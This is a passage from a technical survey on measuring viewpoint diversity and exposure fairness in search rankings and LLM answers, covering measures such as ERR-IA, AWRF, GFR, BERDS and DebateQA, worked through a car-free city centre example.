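Clarke and colleagues also concede that repetition has some value, since a second source can make a reader more confident that a claim is true. A second page arguing for the same viewpoint might make the case better, or be the first one the reader trusts. With α set to 1, the measure would give no credit for this repetition.

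### Intent-aware measures

Alpha-nDCG in its usual form treats every nugget as equally important. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, wanted to account for some meanings of a query being more popular than others. Their intent-aware measures score a list once for each intent, counting only the pages that suit it, and then average the scores:

intent-aware score = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · (score for intent *i*)

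Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that a searcher has intent *i*. This formula can extend almost any ordinary measure, and it gives higher scores to lists that serve the average searcher better.

Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues did not want to divide the list among intents in proportion to their popularity. If 60% of people who search for "Flash" want the Adobe software, six of the ten results in a proportional list would be about that software. But someone who has already found Adobe's official site gets little from five more pages about it.

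Averaging over intents doesn't guarantee variety, though. *Intent-based diversification of web search results* (Chapelle, Ji and colleagues, 2011) compares two lists of three pages for a query whose intents A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One list has three pages for A, and the other has one for each intent. The intent-aware version of DCG scores the repetitive list higher, at 5.97 to 5.17, because it gives the third page for A as much credit as if the first two did not exist.

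Their alternative is ERR-IA, the intent-aware version of expected reciprocal rank. It assumes that people read from the top and stop at the first page that satisfies them:

ERR-IA = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Σₖ (1/*k*) · *R*ᵢₖ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ (1 − *R*ᵢⱼ)

*R*ᵢₖ is the probability that the page at rank *k* satisfies someone with intent *i*, and the product is the probability that no earlier page did. A list therefore gets a higher ERR-IA score if it satisfies many people early, and each repeat of an intent adds less to the score. The varied list scores 0.284 and the other 0.243. Chapelle and colleagues also prove that alpha-DCG is the member of the same family with equally likely intents and a logarithmic discount.

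To score the car example, suppose each of the five viewpoints has a weight of 0.2 and a page has a 0.5 chance of satisfying someone looking for its viewpoint. In the top five, V1 contributes 0.5/1 + 0.25/2 + 0.125/4 = 0.656, V2 contributes 0.5/3 = 0.167, and V3 contributes 0.5/5 = 0.100. The total is 0.923, and multiplying by 0.2 gives an ERR-IA score of 0.185. A list covering all five viewpoints would score higher, at 0.228.

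Unequal weights can reverse this. If V1 has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.15 each, the example's top five, which omits two viewpoints, scores 0.303, while five different viewpoints with V1 first score 0.296. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can leave out some categories altogether. That is reasonable for the query "UPS", where most people want the parcel company, but on a debatable question it amounts to assuming that people search only for the view they already hold. An evaluator who wants to measure coverage should probably use equal weights.

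The evidence for ERR-IA also concerns people looking for one thing. Chapelle and colleagues used Yahoo search logs for 406 shopping queries and checked how well each measure tracked the share of searches in which people clicked at least one result. The correlation was 0.326 for ERR-IA and 0.276 for intent-aware DCG, a statistically significant difference. However, a click on a camera review is weak evidence of whether someone wants to read opposing arguments. In a separate experiment on the same queries, re-ranking with MMR lowered ERR-IA by 2.1% compared with the ordinary ranking, while re-ranking that used the intents raised it by up to 1.8%.

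D#-nDCG combines the share of intents covered with an nDCG score in which a page's gain is its relevance to all the intents, weighted by each intent's probability. In *From Shared Tasks to Benchmark Datasets*, Kato describes the measure as still in use.

### Testing retrievers on contentious questions

Chen and Choi (2024) apply these ideas to opinions in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*. Their benchmark, BERDS, which they revised in 2025, tests whether retrievers (programs that find passages for a query) return several perspectives on questions such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?"

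BERDS has 3,208 questions from three sources. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 of them, each with two perspectives, from pairs of opposing arguments in the Arguana data set. Another 1,176 come from OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions. GPT-4 removed items about personal experience, such as whether someone has ever fired a gun, and wrote a supporting and an opposing perspective for each of the rest. The other 1,032 come from the debate site Kialo. About 9% of these are open questions, such as which alternative to Twitter is best, and can have many answers. Chen and Choi checked 60 examples by hand and found minor errors in two.

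Questions in BERDS have 2.3 perspectives on average. Most of these perspectives state a position without giving a reason, so BERDS mainly measures stance coverage and would not detect that V4 was missing.

The main measure, MRecall@*k*, is stricter than subtopic recall. A question scores 1 if the top *k* passages contain every perspective, or at least *k* perspectives when there are more than *k*, and 0 otherwise. If the reference set contained all five viewpoints, the car example would score 0 at rank 5 and 1 at rank 10.

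Chen and Choi could not label every passage by hand, so they trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to reproduce GPT-4's judgements of whether a passage contains a perspective. On 542 pairs of a passage and a perspective labelled by people, it reached an F1 score of 0.62. A second human reached 0.66 on a subset of the pairs, so the model matches the labels nearly as well as another person would, but the task is hard for both.

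Errors can also add up over a list. The published figures imply that the model found a perspective in about 7% of the passages where people had found none. If such errors were independent, five passages that all lacked a perspective would have about a 30% chance of at least one false match. False matches raise the score and missed perspectives lower it, so it's unclear whether the final results are too high or too low.

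Chen and Choi tested five retrievers on three collections. One of the retrievers, BM25, matches words, and the other four compare numerical representations of meaning. One of the collections, Sphere, is a snapshot of the web with 906 million passages. For the third collection, they downloaded the top 100 Google results for each question and cut them into passages. The retrievers then ranked those passages, so the scores do not measure Google's own ranking. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the top five passages contained every perspective.

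| Retriever | Wikipedia | Sphere | Pages from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8.2 | 24.7 | 21.6 |
| DPR | 6.2 | 3.9 | – |
| Contriever | 14.4 | 30.6 | 26.4 |
| TART | 15.4 | 36.0 | 27.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 17.9 | 39.5 | 35.4 |

Even the best combination failed on about 60% of the questions, most of which had only two perspectives. Relevance was less of a problem, since 67% of the top five passages in the same setting contained at least one of the perspectives. The retriever often returned several passages with the same perspective and missed the other. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

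The collection made a large difference. Every retriever except DPR, which was trained on Wikipedia, did much better on Sphere. To estimate how much of the failure came from the collections, Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from every retriever except NV-Embed-v2. The pool contained every perspective for 63% of the questions on Wikipedia, 81% on the pages from Google and 89% on Sphere. These figures may be somewhat too high, because each extra passage gives the judge model another chance to make a false match. But the gap between 89% and 39.5% is so wide that the ordering of passages must be a large part of the problem, at least on the web collections.

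MMR did little to fix the ordering. It raised MRecall in four of the eight settings Chen and Choi tested and lowered the share of relevant passages in all eight. Chen and Choi suggest that texts can differ in meaning without expressing different perspectives. Having GPT-4 write several perspectives and then searching for each one worked somewhat better, with gains in six settings. For Contriever on Sphere, the two methods had almost the same effect. MMR raised MRecall from 30.6% to 33.6%, and the extra searches raised it to 33.7%.

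When the top five passages contained only one side of a two-sided question, it was more often the supporting side. When Chen and Choi then used the perspectives as queries, searching for a supporting statement made the results more supportive, and searching for an opposing one made them less supportive. A low score can therefore partly reflect the wording of the question.

### Coverage without balance

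None of these measures shows whether each viewpoint in a list gets a suitable share of the reader's attention. The car example has a perfect subtopic recall of 1.0 at rank 10, although V1 has four pages, three of them in the top four, and V4 has only one, in last place.

Alpha-nDCG penalises the repetition of V1, but it would penalise the repetition of any other viewpoint equally. If V1 and V4 swapped places throughout the list, so that four pages discussed access for disabled people and the only page on clean air came last, the score would be the same. Any list with five different viewpoints in its top five also gets a perfect score at rank five, even if both supporting viewpoints always come first.

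Under the for-and-against scheme that BERDS mostly uses, the example's top five consists of four supporting pages followed by one opposing page. This list gets the full score, but a list with the opposing page at the top would get the same score. To tell the two lists apart, an evaluator has to estimate each viewpoint's exposure and compare it with a target distribution.

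## Measuring how much exposure each viewpoint gets in a ranked list

With the logarithmic discount that many list measures use, the only opposing page in a list of five gets 34% of the attention if it comes first and 13% if it comes last.

Exposure measures estimate each viewpoint's share of exposure and compare these shares with a target distribution. Most come from research on fairness in rankings, which usually concerns people, such as job candidates, who lose opportunities when a system ranks them low.

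### From ranks to shares of attention

Position bias is the tendency to look at and click on higher-ranked results regardless of how relevant they are. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational searcher would behave this way. Exposure measures work the same whether or not position bias is rational, because they require only an estimate of how quickly attention falls down the list.

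In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 36 people using copies of Google result pages with an AI-written overview above the links. People still looked most at the top left and read the links in the usual pattern, but they engaged significantly more with the overview. The exposure shares of a list therefore describe only the attention people give the list, which may now be a small part of the total.

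To calculate the shares, an evaluator gives rank *k* a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *k*), adds up the weights of the pages that express each viewpoint, and divides each sum by the total weight of the list. In the car example, the ten weights add up to 4.54.

| Viewpoint | Ranks | Sum of weights | Share of exposure | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (cleaner, safer streets) | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 2.363 | 52.0% | 40% |
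| V2 (public space) | 3, 6 | 0.856 | 18.8% | 20% |
| V3 (shops and deliveries) | 5, 8 | 0.702 | 15.5% | 20% |
| V5 (after transport improves) | 7 | 0.333 | 7.3% | 10% |
| V4 (access) | 10 | 0.289 | 6.4% | 10% |

V1 has four times as many pages as V4 but eight times as much exposure. If we group the viewpoints by stance, those in favour of closing the centre get 71% of the exposure, those in favour of keeping it open get 22%, and the conditional view gets 7%.

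The logarithmic discount is mostly a convention. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness and Relevance* (Sakai, Kim and Kang, 2022) cites two objections that it falls too slowly to model real attention. A common alternative assumes that readers continue from each result to the next with a fixed probability. Little changes if that probability is 0.85, with V1 getting 51.1% of the exposure and V4 getting 4.3%. If it is 0.5, V1 gets 81.5% and V4 gets 0.1%.

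People probably read further down the results when weighing a debatable question than when looking for a phone number, so a discount that grows slowly with rank seems reasonable here. It is still worth checking whether a steeper discount changes the result of a comparison between two search engines.

### Distance from a target

Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, describe a widely used way to compare exposure with a target. Their task was to rank academic papers so that authors in richer and poorer countries got fair exposure. The exposure of author *a* in one ranking is:

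*e*(*a*) = Σᵢ γ^(*i* − 1) · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − *s*ⱼ) · *I*(*i*, *a*)

Here γ is the probability of going on to the next result, which they set to 0.5, and *s*ⱼ is the probability that the paper at rank *j* satisfies the reader, who then stops. *I*(*i*, *a*) is 1 if *a* is an author of the paper at rank *i*, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the exposure of all the authors in group *g* gives the group's exposure, *E*(*g*). The score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the groups' exposures and their targets, *E**(*g*):

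Δ = √ Σ (*E*(*g*) − *E**(*g*))², summed over the groups

To measure each viewpoint's exposure, an evaluator can leave out the authors and add up the exposure of the pages that express that viewpoint. If every page in the car example satisfies half its readers, each rank gets a quarter of the exposure of the rank above, because half the readers stop satisfied and half of the rest give up. V1's exposure is then 1.266 out of a total of 1.333, or 95%.

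The TREC target is the average exposure across all orderings that put more relevant papers first. If the ten car pages are equally relevant, each has a target of 0.133, and V1's four pages have a combined target of 0.533. The distance Δ is 0.83, and most of it comes from V1.

That target allocates exposure by the number of relevant pages, so V1 should get 40% because four of the ten pages argue for it. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, faced a similar problem with Wikipedia articles. Targeting the existing mix of articles would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's gaps, while equal exposure would ignore real differences in relevance. They averaged the mix of relevant articles with an outside standard, which was world population for places and equality for gender.

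The total variation distance shows how much such choices matter. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual shares *p* and the target shares *t*:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵥ − *t*ᵥ|, summed over the viewpoints

With equal targets of 20%, V1 is 32 percentage points over and every other viewpoint is under, so the distance is 0.32. Reaching the targets would require moving 32% of the exposure from V1 to the other viewpoints, even though coverage at rank 10 is complete. The distance would be only 0.12 if the targets were proportional to each viewpoint's number of pages, and 0.22 if they were halfway between equal and proportional, similar to the TREC 2022 compromise.

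Researchers more often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, *m* = (*p* + *t*)/2:

JSD(*p*, *t*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵥ log₂(*p*ᵥ/*m*ᵥ) + ½ Σ *t*ᵥ log₂(*t*ᵥ/*m*ᵥ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The older Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the exposure distribution *p* directly with the target distribution *t*, and becomes infinite if a viewpoint with a target of zero gets any exposure. The TREC 2022 measure, attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), is 1 minus the JSD. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) still uses AWRF to compare reasoning and non-reasoning ranking models.

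With equal targets, the car list has a JSD of 0.10 and therefore an AWRF of 0.90, which seems excellent even though one viewpoint gets over half the attention. The JSD can be used to rank systems against one another, but total variation is easier to interpret.

### Why one fixed list cannot be equal

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, propose that no item should get more exposure, on average, than another item of the same relevance. A single list always breaks this rule, because one of two equally relevant items has to come first. Their solution is to vary the order between searches and measure expected exposure, which is each item's average exposure over all the orders shown. An engine that ordered ten equally relevant items at random for each search would give them all the same expected exposure. The best systems at TREC 2020,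 where each query came up 100 times, all varied their rankings.

Shuffling pages doesn't give viewpoints equal exposure, though. V1 would still get 40% of the exposure on average because it has four pages. An engine would have to shuffle the viewpoints first and then choose a page for each.

Diaz and colleagues also show how exposure relates to the intent-aware measures of diversity. The squared distance from the target has one part that rewards exposure for relevant pages and another that penalises concentrated exposure. Intent-aware measures correspond only to the first part, which helps explain why intent-aware DCG can favour a repetitive list.

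### Averaging over readers who stop at different ranks

An overall share of exposure describes no particular reader. V4's 6.4% is an average over people who reach the tenth result and people who never get that far. The group fairness and relevance (GFR) framework of Sakai and colleagues instead asks what each reader has seen by the time they stop. Its fairness part is:

GF = Σₖ (share of readers who stop at rank *k*) · (1 − JSD(*p*ₖ, *t*))

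Here *p*ₖ is the distribution of viewpoints over the first *k* pages, with each page counting equally. In the car example, people who stop after one or two pages have seen only V1, so the similarity between their distribution and equal shares is 0.39. The similarity rises to 0.72 for people who stop after five pages and 0.95 for those who read all ten.

If 15% of the remaining readers stop at each rank, the list's GF score is 0.49. The highest possible score is 0.80, because a fifth of the readers go past rank 10 and the sum leaves them out. Reaching 0.80 would require perfect balance from the first page onward. A page that expresses several viewpoints can improve the balance, because under GFR a page can belong partly to several groups.

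When relevance labels exist, Sakai and colleagues assume that more readers stop at a more relevant page. The full GFR score is a weighted average of a relevance score and one or more GF scores. With suitable relevance measures, it becomes an average over readers that combines how useful the search has been by the time each reader stops with how close the pages they have read are to the target. The later variants GFRC and GFRC2 apply the idea to text answers.

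GFR can also use distances that account for the order of the categories. On a seven-point stance scale, replacing a strong supporter with a mild one changes a list less than replacing the strong supporter with an opponent, but the JSD doesn't reflect this difference. Sakai and colleagues tried two order-aware distances on restaurant rankings, and one of them sometimes gave a better score to the distribution that looked further from the target. They recommend calculating several distances and examining the cases where the results conflict.

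### Which measures detect which bias

*Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2021) was an early attempt to apply fairness measures to viewpoints. Its measures all follow one template:

bias = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ *F*(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

*F*(*i*) is the difference between the top *i* results and the whole list, and *Z* scales the score. In the measure nDD, *F* is the difference in the share of pages that express a "protected" viewpoint. In the car example, the protected viewpoint could be opposition to closing the centre. Of all the pages, 30% express it, but none of the top four do, so *F* is 0.3 at each of those ranks and falls to 0.1 at rank 5, where the first opposing page appears. nDR compares ratios of protected to unprotected pages, nDKL uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and nDJS uses the JSD to compare all the viewpoints at once.

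To test the measures, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju built artificial lists from three sets of 700 stance labels. One set had 100 labels at each point of the seven-point scale, and the other two had fewer opposing labels. They varied the ranking bias in 21 steps, from lists that put opposing pages first to lists that put them last, and generated 1,000 lists at each step.

All four measures were lowest when there was no bias and rose as bias increased. The nDD measure was best at separating mild levels of bias, while nDKL was better for severe bias, provided that the two sides had similar numbers of pages. If one side had far fewer pages, nDD was best at every level of bias. The researchers advise against nDR, partly because its scores could exceed the intended maximum of 1.

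The measures worked least well when opposing pages were in the minority and ranked last, which is the case an evaluator would most want them to detect. In that case, nDD averaged between 0.55 and 0.85, depending on the set, compared with 1 when those pages ranked first. A minority at the bottom of a list looks less unusual than one at the top, so the same degree of bias gets a lower score.

The same problem affects nDJS, the only one of the four metrics that the researchers applied to several viewpoints at once. It averaged about 0.03 when the list had no bias and 0.18 to 0.21 when the list strongly favoured one viewpoint, but only 0.07 to 0.09 when the list pushed one viewpoint to the bottom. The paper's text swaps the last two cases, but its sampling weights imply this order. An evaluator relying on nDJS could easily overlook a list that ranks only V4 unfairly low.

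*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) checked eleven fairness measures against thirteen desirable properties and found that most had only a few. For instance, measures like nDD cannot show whether the protected group is getting too much exposure or too little.

A more basic flaw for viewpoints is that these measures compare the top of a list with the rest of the same list. A list of ten pages that all support a claim would show no bias at any rank, because the top is no more one-sided than the whole list.

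### Bias in real search results

Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) avoided this flaw by comparing every list with a fixed ideal. Their measure, normalised discounted viewpoint bias (nDVB), has one score for each part of that ideal. Polarity bias is how far the average stance is from neutral. Stance bias is the JSD from equal shares for the seven stances. Logic bias is the average JSD from an equal spread of reasons within each stance.

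They calculate each of the three scores for the top result, the top two and so on, discount by rank, and then average the three scores. The average runs from −1 to 1. Its sign shows whether the list leans against or in favour, and its distance from 0 shows how biased the list is.

In December 2021, the researchers collected the top 50 results from two popular search engines for 15 queries about atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms. Bias ranged from 0.20 to 0.53 across the 30 lists. The scores in their table show 24 lists leaning in favour of the topic and six against, although they count only four against in the text. Results for neutral queries were often as biased as those for slanted queries. Three of the six lists for queries slanted against a topic, such as "why intellectual property rights don't work", leaned in favour of it.

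Neither engine was consistently more biased, but they sometimes disagreed. For "atheism vs theism", one list scored −0.32 and the other 0.32. The underlying averages were both close to neutral (−0.07 and 0.03), so the opposite signs make the disagreement look larger than it was. The sign comes from the polarity score alone, but most of the bias in both lists came from the stance and logic scores.

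A score of 0 is out of reach because one or two results cannot include seven stances. This limit partly explains the average scores of 0.47 for the top ten results and 0.33 for all 50. Draws, Roy and colleagues estimated what was achievable by building the most diverse list they could for each topic from all the pages they had found. These lists averaged 0.29 for the top ten. Re-ranking each original list by stance and reason lowered the top-ten average from 0.47 to 0.35, about two-thirds of the way to 0.29. However, the algorithm used the experts' labels, which an automatic system would have to predict.

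Stance bias also penalises neutral pages. One engine scored worse on it (0.44 on average, against 0.37) largely because it returned more neutral results and fewer opinionated ones. A balanced overview of a debate counts as neutral (0), so ten excellent overviews would get the worst possible stance score. This scoring is hard to defend if the aim is to show readers the arguments on every side.

### Fairness compared with relevance and diversity

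A separate fairness score would be unnecessary if fair lists were always relevant and diverse. Two groups tested whether they are, using Touché 2020, an evaluation in which 21 systems searched for arguments on 49 topics in a collection of debate arguments labelled pro or con. Both groups used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures rank the systems identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

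Sakai and colleagues scored the top ten results against a target of half pro and half con. The ranking of systems by GF had a tau of 0.438 with the ranking by the relevance measure ERR, which means that the two measures put 28% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. Tau was 0.667 (17% of pairs) with iRBU, a relevance measure better suited to gathering information, and 0.648 with the diversity measure D#-nDCG. The best system by D#-nDCG was eighth by GF. Sakai and colleagues also compared each list with an all-pro and an all-con target, and found that 18 of the 21 systems leaned towards pro arguments.

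These moderate correlations probably overstate the connection between fairness and relevance, because part of the correlation is built into GF. When relevance labels exist, GF assumes that readers stop only at relevant pages, so a list with no relevant pages would score 0 however balanced it was.

Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval*, used measures that discount by rank alone and found weaker correlations. They looked at the top five results and treated the stance with fewer relevant arguments as the protected group. With the signs reversed so that a positive tau means agreement, fairness had a tau of 0.08 to 0.27 with relevance, depending on the fairness measure, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. The tau between fairness and alpha-nDCG was 0.07 to 0.33. The fairness measures also gave conflicting results,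 so the choice of measure is important when comparing systems.

They then scored all 32 possible lists of five pro and con arguments and found that much of the disagreement arises when one side has more relevant arguments than the other. When 80% of the relevant arguments were pro, the target was also 80% pro. Five pro arguments in a row then scored 0.15 for unfairness on a scale from 0 to 1, while five con arguments scored 1. Alpha-nDCG gives both lists the same score. When the two sides had equal numbers of relevant arguments, the Kullback-Leibler measure and alpha-nDCG ordered the lists in much the same way, with a tau of 0.84. With alpha raised to 0.9, the tau was exactly 1.

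For two sides with an equal target, a fairness measure may add little to a diversity measure that strongly penalizes repetition. Sakai and colleagues found something similar on ordinary web searches with 3 to 24 meanings per query, where GF and D#-nDCG had a tau of 0.895 when using the same target. Fairness measures are most useful when the target is unequal or when the evaluator wants to know which viewpoint is getting too little exposure.

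### Whether a viewpoint can be treated unfairly

A job candidate ranked tenth may lose an interview, and an author ranked tenth may lose readers. A viewpoint has no interests that a low rank could harm, so applying a fairness norm to viewpoints needs a justification that refers to people.

The best reason to measure exposure by rank is probably that readers tend to adopt whatever view dominates the top results. According to the research that *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reviews, this happens particularly to people with no strong opinion beforehand, and often without their noticing. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) tested whether a measure of exposure could predict such shifts. Their measure, DUO, needs no human labels. It places each page on a line between two sides of a debate and gives higher scores to lists that mix the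 sides near the top. Participants gave their opinion before and after seeing a list that the researchers had manipulated. DUO helped to predict the change in opinion, at least among people who clicked on at least one result. This supports the idea of measuring exposure by rank, but it doesn't validate the other measures or show that equal shares are the right target.

People affected by a policy may also have a claim to be heard. Disabled residents could reasonably object if nobody reading about car-free centres learned how the policy would affect them. But that claim belongs to the residents, and it doesn't obviously entitle V4 to the same exposure as V1.

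If the norm for exposure is based on what readers need, some parts of the fairness literature no longer apply. Giving a viewpoint exposure in proportion to its number of pages makes sense when each page represents an author with an equal claim to attention, but much less sense when the aim is to inform readers. Rarity alone also doesn't justify protecting a viewpoint, since a rare view may be a neglected argument or a baseless one.

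Averaging exposure over many searches can also hide one-sided lists. If half of all searchers got ten supporting pages and the other half got ten opposing ones, expected exposure would be balanced, which would be mostly fair to authors on each side. But no reader would have seen both views. To measure balance for readers, an evaluator should calculate each list's distance from the target and then average the distances, rather than averaging the exposures first.

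Equal shares may also be stricter than readers need. Someone who has read one good page about access for disabled people gains little if V4's exposure rises from 18% to 20%, but a reader who stops before rank 10 misses the argument completely. The smallest share of exposure, which is V4's 6.4% in the car example, is therefore worth reporting alongside the total variation distance.

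## Measuring how many viewpoints one answer covers

V4 appears at rank 10 in the example search results, but the 200-word answer omits it. To detect such omissions, an evaluator usually splits the answer into statements, matches each statement to the reference set and counts the matches.

### Splitting the answer

A single sentence can express several viewpoints, so the first step is to divide the text into statements that each make one point. Evaluators now mostly use a language model for this. Suppose it splits the car answer into six statements:

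- Closing the centre would make the air cleaner.
- Closing the centre would make the streets safer.
- Closing the centre would create more public space.
- Shops would lose trade and get their deliveries late.
- The city should close the centre only after public transport improves.
- The city should charge drivers instead.

The first two both belong to V1.

Each statement has to make sense on its own, because it is matched in isolation. "They would lose customers" is unclear unless "they" is replaced with "shops". If an answer mentions the fear of lost trade only to reject it, splitting might keep the fear and drop the rejection. V3 would count as covered with or without the rejection, since coverage requires only that a viewpoint appears. An evaluator who wants a stricter rule should set it before scoring.

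Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, avoid splitting by training a model to list its perspectives one per line and then write a summary. They score only the list, so a viewpoint would count even if the summary left it out.

### Matching statements to viewpoints

One way to match is to test for entailment with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text, if true, makes a second text true. *Modular Pluralism* uses this method to detect values in responses. Entailment is fairly strict about vague statements. "Wheelchair users could no longer park near the clinic" entails that some disabled people would find access harder, but "getting around may be more difficult" does not. But entailment can be too strict about reported opinions. "Shopkeepers say they would lose trade" doesn't entail that they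 would lose trade, so it helps to word the reference viewpoint as something people believe.

Matching texts by embedding similarity takes fewer resources. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, or embedding, and the evaluator accepts a match if the two embeddings are similar enough. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. As with clustering, opposite claims can have similar embeddings because they share most of their words. Fu and colleagues reduce such errors by training their embedding model on sets of three texts, so that a perspective is closer to one with the same meaning than to one with a different meaning.

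The third option is an LLM judge, which in its simplest form labels the whole answer without splitting it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) has a judge choose between "yes", "no", "both" and "other" for each response. The car answer would presumably get "both", the best possible label, even though it doesn't mention disabled people. PluralEval's judge instead checks each viewpoint in the reference set separately, which would reveal the omission.

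### Coverage and validity

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* pairs coverage with a second score, validity. If *A* is the set of viewpoints in the answer and *R* is the reference set:

coverage = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

validity = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|

The car answer's coverage is 4/5 because it omits V4. Its validity is also 4/5 because one of its five viewpoints, the proposal to charge drivers, is not in the reference set.

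Coverage is not enough without validity, because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views. An answer with 20 different viewpoints, including all five in the reference set, would have perfect coverage but a validity of only 5/20. The other 15 might be irrelevant, or views that nobody holds. Validity is also not enough by itself, since an answer that gave only the case for clean air and safe streets would have a validity of 1/1 but a coverage of 1/5.

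Validity can also be low because the reference set is missing a viewpoint. If the evaluator added the driving fee to the set, the same answer would score 5/6 for coverage and 5/5 for validity. The evaluator should therefore read the unmatched statements before concluding that a model invents viewpoints. A high score isn't evidence that an answer is accurate, because a reference set drawn from public opinion may contain false beliefs.

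### One-to-one matching

The counts above assume that the matching is correct. A common problem is many-to-one matching, in which several statements match the same viewpoint. The table gives invented similarity scores for the six statements, and the evaluator accepts a match at 0.60 or above.

| Statement | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
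| Safer streets | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| More public space | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Lost trade, late deliveries | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Only after transport improves | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Charge drivers instead | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Matching each statement to the viewpoint it most resembles gives five matches from the six statements. Dividing five matches by five viewpoints gives a coverage of 5/5, even though two of the matches are to V1 and none is to V4.

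Counting each matched viewpoint only once would fix this, but not the reverse error, in which one statement matches several viewpoints. For example, "Some people would find it harder to get around" might pass the threshold for both V4 and V5. Fu and colleagues found that this happens partly because reference texts repeat words from the question or use stock moral and legal phrases, which makes them look more alike than they are.

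Their solution, mutual-best greedy matching, prevents both errors. It first masks frequent words from the question. It then pairs a statement with a viewpoint only if each is the other's best match and their similarity reaches the threshold. It removes both from the pool and repeats until no acceptable pair remains. In the example, V1, V2, V3 and V5 each get one statement. That leaves V4 and the statements about safer streets and charging drivers. The best score among these is 0.55, which is below the threshold, so coverage is 4/5.

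Coverage still depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.50, the method would pair safer streets with V4, and coverage would return to 5/5. One-to-one matching is somewhat prone to this error because it can pair a statement whose best match is already taken with a viewpoint the statement barely resembles.

Repetition can also lower validity unfairly. Four matches from six statements would give 4/6, even though the second statement about V1 only repeats the first. Merging statements about the same viewpoint before calculating validity restores the score to 4/5. Fu and colleagues measure repetition separately, as the number of distinct perspectives left after merging near-duplicates, divided by the number listed.

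Duplicates in the reference set cause the opposite problem. If the set contained V1 twice in different words, an answer that stated it once would match only one copy and seem to have missed the other. Such duplicates are common in raw data. Fu and colleagues started with a collection of social situations and machine-written perspectives, and only 48.0% of their samples had no redundant entries. Cleaning raised that share to 90.8%.

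### Nugget recall

Search evaluation already has a similar method for written answers, called nugget recall. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) applies it to systems that retrieve pages and write a response, following a procedure Voorhees described in 2003. An assessor lists the nuggets relevant to the query and marks those that a good response must include as "vital". The others are "okay", which means they are worth including but not essential.

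Recall is the share of the listed nuggets that the answer contains. An evaluator can calculate it over all the nuggets, over the vital ones alone, or over all of them with okay nuggets given half weight. Suppose that in the car example V1, V3 and V4 are vital and V2 and V5 are okay. The answer's recall is 4/5 over all five, 2/3 over the vital ones, and (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 3/4 with half weights.

The distinction between vital and okay is useful for facts, because most people would agree that some details of a topic are minor, but it is riskier for viewpoints. An assessor who saw V4 as a minority concern might mark it okay, and the answer would then have a vital recall of 2/2 despite omitting it. Nugget recall also has no counterpart to validity, so additional claims do not lower the score.

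### DebateQA

In *DebateQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) score answers without splitting them or judging individual matches. Their benchmark has 2,941 debatable questions, such as "How do crop circles form?", with several "partial answers" to each question, each arguing for a single view.

They collected questions from two existing data sets and the web, then removed duplicates, which left 3,216. For each question they looked for documents on domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu, .gov and .org, and dropped questions with fewer than three such documents. GPT-4 then listed the points of view in the three to five most relevant documents. In a manual check, these lists captured 90.4% of the valid perspectives in the documents. GPT-4 then expanded each point of view into a longer explanation, using only the documents it came from.

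Three annotators checked whether each partial answer had support in the documents and addressed the question from a particular perspective. Xu and colleagues removed 767 partial answers (about 6.6%) that at least two annotators rejected. They also told annotators to remove partial answers that violated basic moral standards, so the reference set excludes some views that people hold. They acknowledge that relying on authoritative websites probably also favours mainstream and institutional positions.

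Some partial answers overlap. The question "Does birth order influence personality traits?" has three. In the first, birth order has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" traits. In the second, firstborns score higher on intelligence. In the third, birth order has no effect on four named traits, all of which belong to the Big Five. A model that reported only the lack of an effect would do well on two of the three.

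The main measure, Perspective Diversity, estimates how easily a small language model could reconstruct the partial answers from the answer under test. The small model receives the answer followed by the words "Please restate." The researchers then calculate the perplexity of each partial answer, which is a measure of how poorly the model predicts it:

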